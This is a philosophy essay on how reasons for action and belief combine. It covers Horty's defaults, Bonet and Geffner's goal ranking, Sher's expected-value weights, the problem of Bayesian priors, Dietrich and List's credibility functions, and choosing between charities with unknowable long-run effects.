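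One common response is that only *fundamental* reasons add up. Heat and rain count against a run because they make it miserable, so the fundamental reason is the misery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chris Tucker's principle of Restricted Addition, which is roughly that fundamental reasons always add up if they don't overlap and we hold fixed everything that disables or modifies them. This deals well with the runner, but to apply it we have to know how miserable she would be in each kind of weather, and for that we still need an account of how heat and rain interact.

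### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty introduced an account of reasons that doesn't use numbers in the paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and developed it in a 2012 book with the same title. He starts with default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something interferes. For example, if we know that Tweety is a bird, we may conclude that Tweety flies, but not if we also know that Tweety is a penguin. Some rules have priority over others, as the rule about penguins does over the rule about birds.

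To decide what to conclude, we consider different *scenarios*, or sets of rules that a reasoner might accept. Relative to a scenario, a rule can have three features:

- **Triggered.** The rule's premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. The premise is then a reason for the rule's conclusion.
- **Conflicted.** The same facts and conclusions imply that the rule's conclusion is false.
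- **Defeated.** A triggered rule with higher priority supports a contrary conclusion.

A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered, not conflicted and not defeated. (Horty adds a condition to prevent rules from supporting themselves in a circle.)

Suppose Nora is considering a flat on Canal Street. The letting agent says it is quiet and a neighbour says it isn't. Nora has two rules:

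1. If the agent says the flat is quiet, conclude that it is quiet.
2. If the neighbour says the flat isn't quiet, conclude that it isn't.

Both rules are triggered. If neither has priority, Nora can accept either rule, which then conflicts with the other. She has two acceptable scenarios and no way to choose between them. *Reasons as Defaults* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) describes the same structure in a well-known example. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. If the rule about Quakers has priority, only the conclusion that he was a pacifist remains.

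Horty's theory also lets reasons determine the priorities. Nora has a further rule:

3. If the agent earns a commission on the flat, conclude that rule 2 has priority over rule 1.

The agent does earn a commission. Since nothing opposes rule 3, every acceptable scenario must include it, which leaves four candidates:

| Scenario | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Rule 3 only | No, because it omits rule 2, which is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated |
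| Rules 1 and 3 | No, because rule 2 defeats rule 1 |
| Rules 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | No, because their conclusions contradict each other |

Nora should therefore conclude that the flat isn't quiet, and she can explain why she trusted the neighbour. If she learned that the neighbour wanted the flat for her son, she would have a reason to reverse the priority. Unless she ranked her two reasons about priorities, perhaps by appealing to another reason, she would again be left with two acceptable scenarios.

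Horty models cancelling with rules that exclude other rules. Suppose Nora discovers that the neighbour was talking about a different flat, and has a rule that excludes rule 2 in such cases. An excluded rule can't be triggered, so rule 2 no longer defeats rule 1, and Nora should now conclude that the flat is quiet. The neighbour's word had only outweighed the agent's, so the agent's word prevails once the neighbour's is cancelled.

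Horty also uses exclusion to model what Joseph Raz called *exclusionary reasons*. Suppose a father promises his partner that he will spend his bonus with only their daughter's good in mind. The fact that he would enjoy an espresso machine still counts in favour of buying one, but he has promised not to act on that reason. Some philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons exist, partly because such reasons would sometimes require people to act against the balance of reasons.

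Horty also applies his theory to an argument by Jonathan Dancy, a leading holist. Dancy thinks holism leads to particularism, the view that reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could describe them. But four rules are enough to describe how Nora's reasons gain and lose force. Holism alone therefore doesn't rule out principles, though morality may still be too complicated for a finite set of them.

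The bridge example is harder for Horty's theory. If the rule about the toll has priority over the rules about the film and dinner, it defeats each of them, and we should stay at home even if we could enjoy both. We could add a rule that says to cross if both are available and give it priority over the toll rule, but then we would just be writing down the answer. *The Logic of Reasons*, a chapter on Pollock's and Horty's theories, lists combining reasons among the issues that these theories treat inadequately or not at all. Nair says that theories like Horty's are the best developed for undercutting and for reasons that strengthen or weaken others. Such theories can also imply that dinner and a film together are a stronger reason than either alone, but not that they are strong enough to justify the toll.

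Default rules are also a poor guide to degrees of uncertainty. If Nora applies ten rules to ten unrelated questions and each rule is right 90% of the time, she will accept all ten conclusions, even though the chance that they are all true is only about 35%.

### Deciding by the most important goal

Some decisions are so simple that people can explain them without numbers. Bonet and Geffner (1996), in *Arguing for Decisions*, designed a model of such decisions that a computer could also use. They rank goals by importance and classify circumstances as likely, plausible or unlikely. An action scores +1 on a goal if it is likely to turn out well for that goal, −1 if it is likely to turn out badly, and 0 if it could go either way.

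Their main example is a person who wants a newspaper on a day when it may rain. He cares most about getting the newspaper, then about staying dry, then about not carrying an umbrella.

| Action | Get the newspaper | Stay dry | Avoid carrying an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without an umbrella | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Go with an umbrella | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | +1 |

He compares the actions on the most important goal first, which eliminates staying at home. Next he considers staying dry, which eliminates going without an umbrella, so he takes one. If rain were unlikely, going without an umbrella would also score +1 for staying dry. The two remaining actions would then tie until he reached the least important goal, and he would leave the umbrella behind. In each case we can name the goal that settled the decision, which we couldn't do from the expected utilities alone.

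The model can also represent some interactions. We could include a rule that running in the heat makes the runner overheat, and a stronger rule that it doesn't if cool rain is falling. We would then be stating which reason alters which. But her goals can't interact, because Bonet and Geffner in effect assume that the goals' utilities add up. They also assume that a more important goal always outweighs less important ones, unless success is unlikely, and that unlikely possibilities don't matter.

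The last assumption can be disastrous. Bonet and Geffner describe a patient who will die without a treatment that always has unpleasant side effects. If the treatment is unlikely to work, he will probably die either way, so the two options count as equal on his most important goal. He then compares the side effects and refuses the treatment. But suppose the treatment has a 5% chance of working, death has a utility of −1,000 and the side effects have a utility of −10. Treatment then has an expected utility of −960 and refusal −1,000, so he should take the treatment.

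Bonet and Geffner agree that refusing would be unreasonable, and say that their model is no substitute for decision theory. They suggest reconsidering a decision when a small change in the inputs would change which goal decides it. Here, reclassifying the treatment's success from unlikely to plausible would change the deciding goal from avoiding side effects to avoiding death. But their model isn't enough to settle the decision, because the right choice depends on how unlikely success is and how much worse death is than the side effects.

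### Weight as a change in expected value

Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, does use these quantities. His guiding idea is that the weight of a reason for an act is the difference learning it would make to the act's expected value. Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains why this needs refining. If you learned you were going to win the lottery, the expected value of getting a coffee would rise, because you would be drinking it as a rich person. But winning the lottery isn't a reason to get a coffee.

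Sher therefore measures the weight of a reason for one act as opposed to another. We first find how much better act A is than act B in each state of the world, and average these differences by probability:

EV(A vs B) = the sum, over each state s, of P(s) × (value of A in s − value of B in s)

The weight of a reason R for A as opposed to B is the change in this average when we conditionalize on R:

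w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B, given R) − EV(A vs B)

The lottery no longer causes trouble, because winning it would make getting a coffee and staying in the office better by the same amount.

We can apply the definition to the runner. Suppose four kinds of weather are equally likely, and the difference in value between running and staying at home is:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 10 | −4 |
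| Hot | −2 | 0 |

The average of the four figures is 1. If she learns only that it is hot, the average falls to −1, so heat has a weight of −2. If she learns only that it is raining, the average falls to −2, so rain has a weight of −3. If she learns both, the average is 0, so together they have a weight of −1. These are the weights we started with, now calculated from her probabilities and values.

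Sher proves that we can add the weights of two reasons if the reasons are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the weight of the other. Otherwise, we add the weight of one reason to the weight the other has once we know the first. For the runner, heat has a weight of −2, and once we know it is hot, rain has a weight of +1. We could also start with rain, which has a weight of −3, and heat then has a weight of +2. Both calculations are correct, so we can't learn from them whether she wants rain to cool her or heat to prevent a chill. To find out, we would have to distinguish warm rain from cold rain in the table, and to think of doing that, we would already need some idea of her reasons.

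The main objection is that these weights depend on how likely the reason is to be true. Suppose the runner is already 99% confident that it is hot, and the chance of rain is still 50%. Learning that it is hot changes the average only from −0.96 to −1, so heat has a weight of −0.04, though she finds it as unpleasant as before. According to Schwarz, Sher replies that the probabilities are "deliberative" and may differ from the agent's actual confidence. "Murder is wrong" can then be a very strong reason not to commit murder only if its deliberative probability is close to zero. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and objects that Sher has to choose the probabilities to fit our judgments about reasons.

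Schwarz tentatively suggests comparing what an act adds when the reason is true with what it adds when the reason is false. For the runner, running is worth 1 less than staying at home when it is hot and 3 more when it is cool. The difference is −4, however likely it is to be hot. This difference seems a better measure of how much heat matters to her, though Schwarz isn't sure it would make a good theory of reasons overall.

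On Sher's definition, the weights of reasons come from probabilities and values, so a Bayesian could conclude that the theory already contained reasons. But Sher also shows that if we start with weights that satisfy certain axioms, we can construct probabilities and values that fit the definition. Nair welcomes this result on behalf of philosophers who think reasons are basic. Schwarz is less impressed, because one of the axioms implies that two different reasons can never have the same weight. The mathematics doesn't settle whether reasons are more basic than probabilities and values, just as representation theorems don't settle whether preferences are more basic than utilities. Even if values are more basic, we can still ask the runner why a cool, dry run is worth 10 to her.

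### Scales, arguments and odds

More recent work tries to combine numbers with structure. In *Reason based detachment*, Knoks and van der Torre (2023) study *detachment systems*, which connect an issue and its reasons to a verdict. In a 2024 paper, Knoks, Shao and colleagues represent a reason as a consideration, an issue, and a plus or minus sign. If the issue is whether to go running, heat and rain each have a minus and fresh air has a plus. We could reach a verdict by counting signs, which gives a minus, or by some other rule. Because the rule applies to the whole set of reasons, it can give a minus for heat alone, a minus for rain alone, and a plus for both together. This suits another of Prakken's runners, who enjoys the combination so much that it is a reason to go. But the rule, like a weighing relation, can give this result without explaining it.

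Researchers in weighted argumentation represent reasons as arguments in a network. Each argument has a numerical strength, and some arguments attack others. Suppose your promise to help a man move has a strength of 5, and your headache has a strength of 2. The headache is a reason against helping but leaves the promise at 5, so you should help. If he forced you to promise, that attacks the promise itself and reduces its strength to 0, so you don't have to help. If he only pressed you hard, the pressure might reduce the strength to 3, and you should still help. This method can represent outweighing, cancelling and weakening together, but we have to supply both the strengths and the rule for how much an attack reduces them.

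Numerical strengths are easiest to justify when the reasons are for belief. Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* proposes axioms on which the strengths of direct reasons for belief add up if the reasons don't overlap, and the total determines how much the odds change. In the cup example, the odds that the cup was red were 1 to 4. Its appearance multiplied them by 20, and your friend's testimony divided them by 25, which gives 1 to 5. If we measure each reason's strength by the logarithm of its factor, we can add the strengths instead of multiplying the factors. Under the red light, the factor for the cup's appearance is 1, so the appearance has a strength of 0.

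Leitgeb assumes that reasons have numerical strengths. Nair had noted the same assumption in his own axioms for reasons for belief and in Sher's axioms for reasons for action. To justify it without starting from probabilities and values, we would need plausible principles about when one reason is stronger than another, and a proof that those principles lead to numerical strengths. Nair was optimistic that someone would find them, but he had no concrete proposal.

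## Reasons for probabilities, and choice when they run out

In the shop, the odds that a cup is red start at 1 to 4 because a fifth of the cups are red. When we ask what caused a power cut, or whether a war is coming, we usually have no such count. Conditionalization is a rule for changing our probabilities when evidence arrives, but it doesn't determine which probabilities to start with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors.

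Suppose the lights go out across a town. Dora assigns probability 0.01 to the hypothesis that a secret group sabotaged the grid, and Viktor assigns it 0.9. The electricity company then publishes a report blaming an old transformer. Dora thinks such a report is twice as likely after an accident as after sabotage, so her probability of sabotage falls to about 0.005. Viktor thinks it is twice as likely after sabotage, because people powerful enough to black out a town would arrange a cover story, so his probability rises to about 0.95. Both have coherent probabilities and have conditionalized correctly on the same report.

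Bayesians often reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. If Viktor agreed with Dora about what the report indicates, it would halve his odds of sabotage, and seven independent reports would bring his probability down to about 0.07. This is a good reply when people differ only in the probability they first give a hypothesis. But Viktor's opinion about cover stories is also part of his prior. If he keeps it, seven reports will make him more than 99.9% sure of sabotage.

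### Savage's axioms and reasonable belief

In *Rationality of belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) argue that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for having reasonable beliefs. To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate his ideas. Conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1, so no exam result could change his mind. Most of us would call him deluded, even though he may satisfy every axiom.

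Gilboa and colleagues don't make the same complaint about utilities. They think rationality rules out the belief that smoking is harmless, but doesn't require anyone to like or dislike the smell of tobacco. A Humean about desires can therefore accept their argument.

They criticize the version of Bayesianism common in economics, which is stricter than the versions in philosophy and statistics. Economists often assume that a state of the world specifies everything that could matter, including how people get their information, and that a rational agent has a single probability function over all such states. A statistician choosing a prior for a new drug can consult the results for similar drugs. On the economists' version, the states include those results, so the prior has to represent what the agent thought before she saw them, and information can guide only her later probabilities.

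Gilboa and colleagues use an example of Schmeidler's to show that satisfying the axioms isn't necessary. Your own coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. A stranger then hands you another coin, about which you know nothing. A Bayesian has to give each coin a precise probability of landing heads. The obvious figure is 0.5 for both, although only the figure for your own coin is based on evidence.

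Many people would rather bet on the coin they know, whether they have to bet on heads or tails. No probability function fits this pattern if a win pays the same in every bet. Someone who prefers the known coin when betting on heads must give the unknown coin less than a 0.5 chance of heads, and if she also prefers the known coin when betting on tails, she must give the unknown coin less than a 0.5 chance of tails as well. But the two chances have to add up to 1. Daniel Ellsberg described the same pattern in 1961 with balls drawn from urns. It violates the sure-thing principle, and many people keep to it even after someone explains the principle to them.

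A Bayesian can represent some of the difference between the coins. Suppose you consider every possible bias of the unknown coin equally likely. If it lands heads once, your probability that it will land heads again rises to 2/3, while one more toss of the known coin barely changes your probability for that coin. So a Bayesian's probabilities reflect how much evidence she has, because they determine how easily she will change her mind. But this doesn't explain the preference for betting on the known coin, and we still need a reason to consider every bias equally likely.

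Another approach, *imprecise probabilities*, represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. For example, you might give the unknown coin a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, and the same range for tails. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people rank options by their lowest expected utility across the set, a rule called *maxmin*. If utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on either side of the unknown coin is then worth $30 and a bet on the known coin is worth $50, so you prefer the known coin both times.

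Imprecise probabilities still require reasons, because we have to decide which probability functions belong in the set. If we include every possible prior, we will never learn anything about the coin. Some of those priors favour heads so strongly that 1,000 tails would hardly change them, and others favour tails just as strongly, so the range of probabilities would stay as wide as before.

Gilboa and colleagues think that inferring a person's prior from her preferences, as Savage does, doesn't solve this problem for unfamiliar questions, because she has to consider the probabilities before she can form sensible preferences. In their example, Bob has to choose between a certain prize and a prize that depends on whether a nuclear war breaks out in Asia within five years. He can choose between two dishes without much thought, but he can't have a sensible preference here until he has considered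 how likely the war is. If he doesn't know, the completeness axiom still requires him to have a preference but gives him no reason for one. Transitivity is more helpful, because it lets him combine a reason to prefer A to B with a reason to prefer B to C into a reason to prefer A to C.

### Rules for choosing a prior

Some Bayesians, often called objective Bayesians, think there are rules that determine which prior we should have. The oldest is the principle of indifference, also known as the principle of insufficient reason. It requires us to give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. A more general rule is to choose the prior with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that fits what we already know.

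These rules give sensible results for dice and coins. They are harder to apply to an example in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), also by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. You see a poster for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have no idea what either word means, and they could refer to enzymes or to grammatical structures in an ancient language. How likely is it that all cydophines are abordites? If the possibilities are "yes" and "no", the answer is 1/2. But you could also list four possibilities: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, nothing is both, or the two are logically independent. The answer is then 1/4. The principle doesn't determine which list to use, and the maximum entropy rule has the same problem.

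If we list only "war" and "peace" as the possibilities, the principle of indifference makes war 50% likely in any year and any part of the world. We know far too much about war to accept that, but wars differ too much from one another for us to estimate the probability by counting how often they have happened. Gilboa and colleagues think most economic decisions are like this, because people know too much to adopt a symmetric prior and too little to calculate a better one.

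An objective Bayesian could defend one list of possibilities as simpler or more natural than the others. She may well be right, but that would then be her reason for the prior. She would have accepted the critics' main point, that priors need reasons which coherence and conditionalization don't provide.

### Evidence as whatever raises a probability

Another Bayesian reply is that the theory already includes an account of reasons for belief. Evidence E is a reason to believe a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than it was before, or, in symbols:

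P(H given E) > P(H)

This definition agrees with common sense in most cases. By a matching definition, the founder's resignation was a reason to doubt that the start-up would succeed, because it lowered the probability of success.

By the same definition, however, the electricity company's report is a reason for Viktor to believe in sabotage, because it raised his probability from 0.9 to 0.95. For Dora, it is a reason to doubt that there was any. We can't use the definition to show that Viktor has misjudged the report, because whether something raises a probability depends on the prior.

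We could give Viktor evidence about cover stories. Suppose historians study fifty old power cuts and find that the companies' reports were honest every time. If Viktor thinks saboteurs also control historians, the study may make him even more confident. We might then look for evidence that historians are independent, but his prior would again determine what that evidence showed. Evidence can support one part of a prior if we take other parts for granted, but it can't support the whole prior, because evidence doesn't raise or lower any probability without a prior.

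Subjective Bayesians, who think that any coherent prior is permissible, can accept this. They can hold that something is a reason only relative to a person's prior, much as Humeans hold that reasons for action depend on a person's basic desires. This view is consistent, but it lets us say only that we don't share Viktor's prior, not that he is unreasonable.

### The right probability for the wrong reason

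People can also have a good probability for a bad reason. Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, borrows an example from John Turri about two jurors in a murder trial. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both hear and understand strong evidence against the defendant, and both become confident that he is guilty. The evidence convinces Miss Knowit, but Miss Not is confident because he looks suspicious. Both have the probability that the evidence supports, but Miss Knowit has clearly done better.

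The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers say that both jurors' confidence has *propositional* justification, because there are good reasons for it, but only Miss Knowit's has *doxastic* justification, because she bases it on those reasons.

Gibbs thinks it isn't enough for a Bayesian to add that people should base their probabilities on the evidence. Suppose two people each give the right probability to "P or Q", where P and Q can't both be true. One noticed that P and Q exclude each other, and so added their probabilities. The other got the number from reading tea leaves. The second person failed to base her probability on the rules of coherence, which is a different mistake from ignoring evidence about P or Q. Conditionalizing won't make up for this, because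 it preserves coherence only in someone whose prior was already coherent.

For most Bayesians, coherence is part of what makes a probability the right one to have. So if a justified probability must be based on whatever makes it right, people have to base each of their probabilities partly on the coherence of the whole set. The two usual accounts of basing make this impossible:

- **A basis is a cause.** The coherence of the whole set would then have to cause each probability in it. But the set can't be coherent until it contains that probability.
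- **A basis is something the person takes to be a reason.** Miss Knowit would then have to check that all her probabilities are coherent. Gibbs gives a calculation of how long it would take to check 138 propositions for consistency with a truth table. Even a machine that read each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years.

If either account were right, nobody would come close to having well-based probabilities, and Bayesians couldn't explain why Miss Knowit is doing better than Miss Not.

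Gibbs's solution, which develops an idea of Ian Evans's, defines basing in terms of dispositions. Miss Knowit bases her confidence on the evidence if she is disposed to revise that confidence when the evidence turns out to be worthless. If she discovered that the police had fabricated all the evidence, she would stop being confident. Miss Not would stay confident, but she might change her mind if she learned that the defendant looked suspicious only because of the lighting. Similarly, people can base their probabilities on coherence without ever checking them all, if they are disposed to revise them when they conflict.

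Dispositions can also reveal when the reasons people give aren't their real ones. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, people read about a case of incest that the researchers had designed to have no bad consequences. Many said it was wrong because of its bad consequences. When the researchers reminded them that there weren't any, they kept their opinion and looked for other reasons, or admitted they couldn't think of one.

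A Bayesian may object that dispositions like these are just conditional probabilities. Miss Not would stay confident if the evidence were worthless, so she must give a high probability to the defendant's guilt even on that assumption. This may be true of her, but a conditional probability represents how likely she now considers his guilt on an assumption, not what she would think if she learned that the assumption was true. She could have the same conditional probabilities as Miss Knowit and fail to follow them.

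The dispositional account is a good solution to the problem of the two jurors, but it doesn't help with Viktor. If he discovered that the company had never published a report, he would become less confident of sabotage. He would also correct any incoherence he noticed. He bases his confidence on the report and on coherence, so to criticize him, we have to ask whether he has good reasons for his prior.

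### Deriving a prior from reasons

In *Reasons for (prior) belief in Bayesian epistemology*, Dietrich and List (2013) model where priors come from. They consider rules such as maximum entropy rather ad hoc, and prefer to derive a prior from considerations about the possibilities themselves. For example, a scientist might find a hypothesis more credible because it is elegant, or less credible because it resembles a conspiracy theory.

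They adapt the two axioms of their model of preferences. If the same reasons are true of two possibilities, the possibilities have the same probability. If we add reasons that are true of neither, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Provided that the possibilities are varied enough, these axioms hold exactly when there is a *credibility function*, Cr, which assigns a number to each combination of reasons such that:

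probability of x = Cr(the agent's reasons that are true of x) / the sum of Cr(the agent's reasons that are true of y), over every possibility y

The probability of each possibility is proportional to the credibility of the reasons that are true of it. We divide by the sum only to make the probabilities add up to 1.

In their example, Christian has agreed to meet his friend Rohit in Washington at noon tomorrow. They haven't agreed on a place and can't contact each other, and they have never met there before. Christian considers four places and three reasons: one arrives in Washington there, the place is world-famous, and access to it is restricted. When all three reasons are on his mind, he might have the probabilities in the third column:

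| Place | Reasons true of it | Probability with all three reasons | Probability without "one arrives there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Station | One arrives there | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Lincoln Memorial | World-famous | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| White House | World-famous, restricted access | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Hillary Clinton's apartment | Restricted access | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The numbers in the third column add up to 1, so we can also use them as the credibilities of the four combinations of reasons. Suppose Christian stops thinking about where people arrive. None of his remaining reasons is true of the station, so we need a credibility for having no reasons at all. Dietrich and List rank this empty combination between "world-famous, restricted access" and "restricted access" alone, so we give it 0.05. The four credibilities then add up to 0.56, and the station's probability falls to 0.05 / 0.56, or about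 0.09. The other three places become more probable, but their ratios stay the same. For example, the Lincoln Memorial is still one and a half times as likely as the White House.

The empty combination also gives the numbers a clear meaning. In their proof, Dietrich and List compare every possibility with one to which none of the reasons applies, such as an ordinary street corner. A credibility of 0.49 for the station and 0.05 for the corner means that Christian considers the station 9.8 times as likely as the corner.

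Reasons can interact in this model. The reasons for the White House and the Lincoln Memorial differ only in that the White House has restricted access, which makes it two thirds as credible as the Memorial. But restricted access makes the apartment only a fifth as credible as the street corner. Perhaps Christian thinks that the White House's fame makes up for the guards, since friends could meet outside the fence. The function represents this interaction but doesn't explain it, as with preferences.

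Viktor may have left out a reason, as Lena did, by thinking only about the powerful people who would benefit from sabotage and not about how hundreds of them would keep it secret. Or, like Jonas, he may have considered everything relevant but weighed it badly, finding the combination too credible.

Dietrich and List relate this to a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on. Aumann proved that these probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. But two people with the same credibility function can have different priors if they have different reasons in mind, so they may continue to disagree unless they share their reasons as well as their probabilities.

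Like the model of preferences, this one doesn't specify which reasons people ought to have, so we could give Viktor's prior a credibility function too. Dietrich and List say that theories of knowledge differ on whether a hypothesis's elegance, for example, is a reason to believe it.

### Could ordinary updating do the same?

Dietrich and List point out that if the four places are Christian's most basic possibilities, a Bayesian can't explain his probabilities by saying that he started with 0.25 for each place and then conditionalized on something he learned. Someone who conditionalizes rules out some of her basic possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the others. Christian hasn't ruled out any of the places, so all four should still have a probability of 0.25.

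A more flexible rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, lets experience change a person's probabilities without making her certain of anything. Christian could use it to move directly to 0.49, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01. But what he learned would then have to be those same probabilities, which hardly explains how he got them.

The stronger objection is that we should describe the possibilities more finely. Suppose we divide each place into 49 equally likely possibilities, which differ in what Rohit had for breakfast, which guidebook he owns, and so on. Christian starts with 196 possibilities and then learns something that rules out none of those at the station, 19 at the Lincoln Memorial, 29 at the White House and 48 at the apartment. That leaves 49, 30, 20 and 1, which give exactly the new probabilities in the table.

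Dietrich and List admit that this can work and may even be plausible in some cases. But they say it may require us to attribute a very complicated set of possibilities to Christian, particularly if he changes his mind more than once. They leave a full reply for later work.

Their point about repeated changes is good. When Christian stops thinking about where people arrive, he would have to rule out 44 of the 49 station possibilities to get the probabilities in the last column. If he then thinks about it again, the station's probability should return to 0.49. But someone who conditionalizes can't restore a possibility she has ruled out. We would have to divide the places even more finely from the beginning to have enough possibilities for every later change. It is much simpler to say that he thought of a reason, forgot it and remembered it.

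Bayesians could also reject the assumption that Christian started with equal probabilities. He has probably met people at stations before and never at a politician's apartment, so he already had evidence about where friends meet. This seems right, and Dietrich and List allow that background beliefs can affect how credible he finds each combination. But his experience of stations supports a prediction about Rohit only if he already thinks new cases tend to resemble old ones. If we keep asking where his probabilities came from, we will eventually reach some he didn't get from evidence.

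### Two charities with obscure effects

Someone who looks for reasons may also find too few to choose any particular probability. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a public health official deciding whether to give babies a new vaccine. It would prevent some deaths and cause others, but nobody knows how many. They argue that she shouldn't pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them, since she will have to face bereaved parents whatever she decides. She could follow her profession's usual practice or choose the option with the least bad worst case. They concede that neither is perfectly rational, because the first can bias her towards the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle.

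The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a similar problem about charity in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets that save children's lives, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants the wishes of seriously ill children. If we consider only the direct effects, the malaria charity seems much better. But saving lives may increase or reduce population growth, which may affect economic growth, technology and the use of resources for centuries. These effects could be far larger than the direct ones, and there are reasons to expect good ones and reasons to expect bad ones.

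Suppose a donor cares equally about everyone, whenever they live. She thinks the direct effects of giving to the malaria charity are 1 unit better than those of giving to Make-A-Wish. The difference in indirect effects could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, where negative numbers favour Make-A-Wish. She has at least three options.

She could force herself to make a best guess. If she guesses that the indirect difference is 3, the malaria charity is better by 4, and if she guesses −3, Make-A-Wish is better by 2. Taking the middle of the range gives 0, so the malaria charity is better by 1. But if the range went down to −1,010, the middle would be −5, and Make-A-Wish would be better by 4. Nobody has a good reason to prefer −1,000 to −1,010 as the lower limit, but the donor's choice would depend on which one she used.

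Best guesses are often useful, even on difficult questions. Election forecasters, for example, can record their guesses and learn from their mistakes. But the donor can't check a guess about how her gift will affect the twenty-fourth century, so she can't learn whether her guesses are any good.

Her second option is to use imprecise probabilities and leave the choice undetermined. The total difference then ranges from −999 to 1,001. According to a rule called *maximality*, she should prefer one charity only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in her set. Neither does, so she has no preference, much like Hanna with her range of weights. Changing the lower limit to −1,010 doesn't affect this verdict, which is an advantage over guessing. Nor does doubling the direct benefit of the bed nets, as we would expect from the small-improvement test.

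The trouble with this option is that almost everything we do has obscure effects on the distant future. If these effects leave undetermined which of two charities the donor should choose, they probably also leave undetermined whether she should give at all. She could still rely on other reasons, such as a promise to a friend, but her concern for everyone's welfare would hardly ever determine what she should do.

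If she tries to settle the matter by considering the worst that switching could do, she should stay with whichever charity she usually gives to. Switching from Make-A-Wish could make things worse by 999, and switching from the malaria charity could make things worse by 1,001.

### Giving ungrounded reasons no weight

The donor's third option is to give zero weight to reasons that point in different directions and that she has no principled way to weigh. She has fairly good evidence about how many lives bed nets save, so she counts the direct advantage of 1. The speculations about population and technology point both ways, and she has no principled way to weigh them, so she counts them as 0. The total is 1 + 0, so she gives to the malaria charity.

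Many people would choose the malaria charity on roughly these grounds, even if they accept that the distant future matters a great deal. But the donor seems to be ignoring the largest stakes, since the indirect effects could be a thousand times more important than the direct ones. It would be strange to leave them out just because they are hard to estimate.

She can reply that the size of the stakes doesn't help her choose between the charities, because there is as much to lose on one side as on the other. This is fair as a reply about which charity to choose, but it would be a bad reason not to investigate. Suppose that for 5 units a team of researchers could find out whether the indirect difference was close to −1,000 or to 1,000. If she gave no weight to indirect effects in any decision, she would refuse to pay. However, if the difference turned out to be close to −1,000, she would switch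 to Make-A-Wish and avoid a loss of about 1,000 units. If it turned out to be close to 1,000, she would give to the malaria charity as before and lose only the 5 units. The large stakes therefore count in favour of the research, and only its small cost counts against it. Her rule covers only reasons that point in different directions, so it allows her to pay.

A harder objection is that the result depends on how she groups her reasons. Suppose she has good evidence that one indirect effect of the bed nets, more crowded schools, is worth −3. The malaria charity still wins by 1 if she sets this effect aside with the other indirect effects, but Make-A-Wish wins by 2 if she counts it separately. She should presumably count it, because the rule is meant to separate reasons by how well she can weigh them, and she can weigh this one. But the quality of evidence varies by degrees, so she needs a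 cut-off, and any exact cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

She must also decide what to do when most of her ungrounded reasons favour one option. If a hundred speculative arguments favoured Make-A-Wish and only one favoured the malaria charity, the arguments would still conflict, but it would be odd to give the hundred no weight because of the one. She could say that the imbalance is itself a reason she can weigh. However, many of the hundred arguments might rest on the same doubtful assumption, in which case she would learn little by counting them.

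The grouping can even change from one comparison to the next. Suppose there are three charities, and their direct effects are worth 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A and C both distribute bed nets in similar districts, so the donor can compare their indirect effects, and she has good evidence that C's are better by 10. B grants wishes, so she can't compare its indirect effects with those of either A or C. Her rule then leads to these preferences:

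- She prefers A to B by 1, on direct effects alone.
- She prefers B to C by 1, on direct effects alone.
- She prefers C to A by 8, because she can weigh all the reasons.

Her preferences form a cycle, like those of the car buyer whose motivating reasons changed with each pair of cars. She could avoid it by considering all three charities at once, eliminating A because C is better on reasons she can weigh, and then choosing B over C. But if C weren't available, she would choose A over B, so adding C changes her choice between A and B even though she doesn't support C. She could instead ignore all indirect effects, even those she can compare, but then she would choose A over C despite good evidence that C is better. This problem seems to me the most serious of the objections, because it doesn't depend on a vague cut-off.

 

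The last charge is that she merely acts as if the indirect effects cancelled out. An observer who saw her give to the malaria charity could describe her as expecting the indirect effects to make a difference of exactly 0. She would deny this, since she has no best guess about those effects. As with other as-if arguments for Bayesianism, a description that fits her choice may not give her reason for making it.

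The two attitudes can also lead to different choices. Suppose she hears a new speculative argument that favours Make-A-Wish by about 2 units. If she expected the indirect effects to cancel, the argument would bring the total to −1, and she should switch to Make-A-Wish. If she has set the indirect effects aside because she can't weigh them, one more speculation doesn't make them easier to weigh, and she will still pay for bed nets.
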